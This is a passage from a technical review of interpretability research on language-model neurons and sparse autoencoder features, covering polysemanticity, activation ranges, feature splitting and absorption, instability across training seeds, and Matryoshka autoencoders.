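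Ait Hou and Hwa say that these features conflate the senses of a word, but a feature for singular nouns or for formal prose would also activate equally on both kinds of bank. Their main example, feature 5132 from layer 8, supports this objection. It is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't be identifying any one of them. Sampling error is also a problem, because with about ten sentences per sense, the estimated difference has a standard error of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, almost as large as the cut-off.

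Ait Hou and Hwa examined pairs of inputs that activate neurons flagged as polysemantic by standard scores. About 57% of the pairs shared a word and did not involve a different concept. This figure covers only inputs containing polysemous words, in a dataset built around them, so it doesn't measure how much polysemanticity is illusory overall. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for word recognition, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 lost the label, and 10.4% on average over all layers. They consider this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word.

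They also tested whether some neurons affect one sense of a word more than the other. For 53 words, they ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises when the model predicts a text less well.

| Ablated neurons | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
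| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the B-selective neurons has a clear effect. Ablating the A-selective neurons has an effect no larger than ablating random neurons, although it goes in the other direction. So the evidence that individual neurons carry separate senses is mixed, while the finding that shared words make activations similar is very consistent.

A feature that responds to "bank" in every sense counts as monosemantic by word but polysemantic by concept, so much of the disagreement about it is over what to call it. It can be a useful intermediate step for the model, and it isn't evidence of superposition. But it doesn't meet Yao and colleagues' input condition, and anyone who used it to find texts about finance would also get texts about rivers. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a feature's top examples all contain the same word and, if so, testing the feature on that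 word's other senses. A judge who saw only top examples about savings banks couldn't tell whether the feature responds to the word or to the concept.

### One meaning per activation range

A polysemantic neuron's different meanings may correspond to different ranges of activation strength. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* for neurons in models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a layer's output vector. They ran labelled texts, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business and technology, through the models and examined each neuron's activations separately for each label. The activations for each label roughly followed a normal distribution, and for the most relevant neurons these distributions had different means and limited overlap. In GPT-2's early layers, however, they overlapped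 heavily.

Haider and colleagues therefore assign each concept a range of activations instead of a whole neuron:

$$[\,\mu - \tau\sigma,\; \mu + \tau\sigma\,],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about the concept, and $\tau$ sets the width. Neuron 1525 in the Llama model is an example. Technology articles near the mean are about microprocessors and other core technology. Those near the upper end also involve business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the lower end include one about a gene that turns animals into marathon runners.

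How well a range identifies a concept depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 on sport and 2 on technology, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With $\tau = 1$, the range for technology runs from 1 to 3 and contains 68% of the technology texts and 16% of the sport texts. If both topics are equally common, 81% of the texts in this range are about technology. If sport is ten times as common as technology, only 30% are about technology.

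The pattern also doesn't show that the model uses ranges. If the model represents each concept as a direction in superposition, a concept's presence shifts almost every entry of the vector by a fixed amount, and the other concepts present add variation around it. This alone would give roughly normal distributions with different means. Interventions provide better evidence. Haider and colleagues report that changing a neuron only within a concept's range does up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the neuron entirely. Some of this benefit is expected, because the narrower intervention leaves the neuron unchanged on many texts.

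Ranges cause a particular difficulty on the output side. Since the activation only scales a neuron's direct effect on the logits, activations of 1 and 3 promote the same words in the same order, and a negative activation reverses the list. If low activations meant sport and high ones technology, the neuron would still promote the same words for both. Later layers could in principle treat the ranges differently, because their neurons are non-linear. For example, with a neuron's activation $x$, the combination

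$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$$

is positive only when $x$ is between 1 and 3. But this takes three ReLU neurons to read one range, and distinct distributions on the input side don't show that a model has learned to do it.

For SAE features such as the one for Arabic script, one can limit the claim of monosemanticity to strong activations. This leaves open whether weaker activations have a separate meaning.

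### Whether one meaning in implies one meaning out

A feature's input and output weights are separate, so a single meaning on the input side doesn't guarantee one on the output side. A feature that promotes only the word "bank" would have very high kurtosis even if it activated on texts about both rivers and money. A feature that activates only on JavaScript could have low kurtosis because it usefully promotes dozens of different tokens, from brackets to keywords.

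Coherent inputs and coherent outputs do seem to be related on average. Dravid and colleagues choose Rosetta Neurons, which recur in two models, purely by their activations, and these neurons have more selective outputs than the rest. But they don't necessarily have coherent inputs, since both models could learn the same mixture. In one experiment, they used the activations of a Rosetta Neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.98. Another neuron that activates on JavaScript but isn't a Rosetta Neuron scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is strong evidence about the first neuron's inputs, but the experiment didn't test which words it promotes.

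## Feature splitting, absorption and the choice of grain

How broad a concept a feature represents depends partly on the size of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE with 512 features and another with 4,096 on the same one-layer model. The smaller one has a single base64 feature, which seems to activate on every token of a base64 string. The larger one has three. One responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third activates on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

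This is feature splitting, and it revealed a difference that the broad base64 feature couldn't show. The letter and digit features promote mostly the same tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token made of digits is usually followed by something else.

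*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting does little harm if the narrower features are easy to find and together cover the broad concept. But Chanin and colleagues found that a broad feature often remains and fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because narrower features activate on them instead. They call this feature absorption.

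### Why merged features cost less

Take the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" by a direction $\mathbf{w}$, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. At the word "short", the model's vector is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
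| "Starts with S" feature activates on | every word with S | every word with S except "short" |
| "Starts with S" feature adds | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ |
| "Short" feature adds | $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{s}$ |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption needs only one active feature. The SAE keeps the general feature inactive on "short" by changing that feature's encoder direction to $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{w}$, whose dot product with $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}$ is zero.

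Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity cost falls steadily as absorption increases. If $\delta$ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}} .$$

If the general concept is present in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one, complete absorption reduces the average number of active features per case from 0.30 to 0.25. Templeton and colleagues' penalty also counts the length of the decoder direction, but absorption still lowers the penalty for "short" from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41.

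Full splitting happens for the same reason. If every text about maths were about either algebra or geometry, the algebra and geometry features could each include the "math" direction, and a general math feature would be unnecessary.

Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four independent concepts, and it recovered all four perfectly. When they let one concept occur only together with another, the SAE learned exactly the pattern in the table. TopK-style SAEs learned it too, even though they have no sparsity penalty, because merging two features frees a slot for another feature.

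In less tidy data, absorption was partial. When the strength of the general concept varied, for example, the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 if the specific concept was also present at full strength. A feature may therefore activate weakly on a clear example of its concept because another feature represents most of it.

Sparsity can also favour the general feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite case, in which a feature for "fruit" replaces those for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, $k$ specific concepts are present at once. Each consists of a shared direction of length 1 plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$. A single general feature costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing parts, so it is cheaper when

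$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. With one fruit, the general feature never has an advantage. This fits Chanin and colleagues' example, because a token belongs to only one word. In 12 of 16 settings with TopK SAEs trained on artificial data, the switch occurred at the point given by the formula. The evidence from a real language model is less direct, because Zhang and colleagues developed their measure after finding that word-family size dominated their preregistered measure.

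### The first-letter test

Counting the cases a feature misses requires knowing the right answer for every input. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, since a program can check a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to predict from this vector whether the word starts with that letter. They compared the probe with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to it, using words held out from the probe's training.

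The comparison used Google DeepMind's published Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Precision and recall here measure the feature itself, not a description of it. No SAE matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. The best balance was at roughly 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it also varied by letter.

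One of the better features, number 6510 in layer 3, detects words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

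Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature supplied the information about the first letter.

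To measure how often absorption happens, the researchers first allow for ordinary splitting, such as one SAE's separate features for "l" and "L". Each further feature counts as a feature for the letter if adding it to a classifier raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then look at words that the probe gets right but on which none of these features is active. Such a word counts as a case of absorption if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling and that feature's direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe gets right.

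They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer active at a time. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token. By this measure, other features have absorbed about half of the words that the probe recognises, so the letter features miss them.

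The measure probably undercounts absorption of first letters. It counts a case only when the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to a later position. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which absorption occurs whenever a general feature fails on any part of a more specific concept. However, first letters are unusually prone to absorption because a word like "short" always starts with S. Few words always indicate sadness or sarcasm, so the rate for such concepts could be much lower.

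### Coherent examples and missing cases

Top-activating examples can't reveal this problem. If all of feature 6510's top examples were words that start with S, the feature would meet Yao and colleagues' input condition. Random inactive passages are unlikely to help much either, since few of them will contain an absorbed word. Tian and colleagues' test with newly written examples can find such gaps, but only if the new texts include words that the feature misses.

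Chanin and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a feature is interpretable only if it behaves the way its activations suggest on a reasonable inspection. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, so every such word it misses counts against it. One could instead keep the looser criterion and change the description to "starts with S, except for 'short'". That would be more accurate, but a description with a long list of unrelated exceptions hardly picks out one concept. If a feature's name is meant as a claim about the concept, the input criterion needs to include recall as well as precision.

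Absorption also creates a mismatch between a feature's inputs and its outputs. The "short" feature activates on one word but adds the directions for both the word and its first letter. The general feature still adds a clean "starts with S" direction, but it doesn't activate on "short". Ablating the general feature would therefore remove the first-letter information from most S words but not from "short".

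In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different first letter by setting the original letter's feature to zero and raising the new letter's feature to its usual value. This changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures.

### Are SAE features basic units?

Splitting and absorption both suggest that an SAE's features aren't a fixed list of the model's concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its members can be broken down further.

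One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert features from a larger SAE into it. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now added twice. In tests on GPT-2, features whose decoder directions had no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in one with 768, including a feature that responds to "make sure". The smaller SAE therefore lacked some concepts altogether and represented others more coarsely.

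Leask and colleagues then looked for parts within features by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 features and rebuilds each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. One would expect the last part if the Einstein feature had absorbed the first-letter direction. Other parts are harder to explain, such as the one for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system.

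The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In another test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the parts are informative. But the other four candidates were chosen at random, so a rough match in topic was often enough to identify the feature.

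These results are good evidence that many directions in large SAEs combine simpler ones. The model could still have a separate unit for Einstein, since it may store facts about him that "scientist", "Germany" and "famous" together wouldn't retrieve. The simpler directions may not be basic either, because the meta-SAE is also trained to use few features. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units.

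### Different random seeds

If an SAE found a unique set of features, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

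Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

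A feature that appears in only one SAE can still be interpretable. One such feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description has a detection score of 0.865, but the closest match in the other SAE is unrelated. Shared features have better descriptions on average, but a feature that passes an interpretability test might not appear in another training run.

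Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear in another SAE. The average was about 75%, but many features reappeared in almost every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models and SAE sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by decoder direction alone.

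The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The unstable features don't reappear individually across seeds, but together they cover much the same region of the model's internal space. This suggests that much of the difference between seeds is in how the SAEs divide up the same information. For example, suppose one SAE has three features along perpendicular axes, and another has a feature in the direction (1, 1, 1). That feature's cosine similarity with each axis is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, even though the first SAE can represent the same direction by combining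 its three features.

Two features can also respond to nearly the same inputs but have different output scores. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two separately trained one-layer models and found a pair of features that respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output scores across the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their scores for the other tokens seem to be mostly noise.

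### Nested autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues' main version has 65,536 features, and training requires the first 2,048 to rebuild the model's vector without any of the rest. The first 6,144 must also do so on their own, as must the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

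$$\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}$ uses only the first $m$ features.

Suppose the first group has a general feature for female words and a later group has one for the name "Lily". The first group can't use the later feature, so it would reconstruct "Lily" badly if the general feature were inactive. This keeps the general feature active and prevents absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that covered "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer activated on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had specific features for "Lily" and "Sue", and a general feature that still activated on both.

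On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, the results were:

| | Standard SAE (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating a concept, for instance at removing the influence of gender from a classifier of professions. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs stayed as good or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

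The two kinds of SAE had similar automated interpretability scores, despite the tenfold difference in absorption. First-letter features are only a small part of an SAE, so absorption among them shouldn't change the average much, but the result shows that an SAE can have a good average score and still have a lot of absorption.

Nesting only partly solves these problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that Matryoshka SAEs have much less splitting and absorption than other designs, but that their features still need to be less redundant and more stable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current SAE methods on visual data and found that both complete absorption and a gradual, "soft" form still systematically damage the concept hierarchies.

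### Choosing the grain

Some researchers would rather have too much splitting than too little. A model's computation can still be traced when a concept is split across several features, whereas a feature that mixes unrelated concepts is misleading. Chanin and colleagues likewise don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since separate features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" are easy to identify, and some tasks may need the distinction.

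This argument holds only up to a point, because an SAE with unlimited features could give each possible input its own feature. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but its features wouldn't show what the inputs have in common. The argument also doesn't apply to absorption. Someone who finds a feature for "l" will probably look for one for "L", but feature 6510's activating examples give no reason to look for a separate feature for "short".

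Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the model's internal space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. The two interpretability criteria don't settle the choice, because the single base64 feature and the narrower ones that replace it can all have coherent inputs and promote base64 tokens. The single feature is more convenient for finding base64 strings, while the narrower ones are needed to explain why the model predicts fewer digits after a digit.

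Gaps in a feature matter more when its use depends on catching every case. Chanin and colleagues mention detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, where unnoticed gaps could give false reassurance. Anyone using a feature as such a detector should measure its recall on labelled examples, including unusual ones, and compare it with a linear probe, since probes did better than the features of every SAE in the first-letter test.
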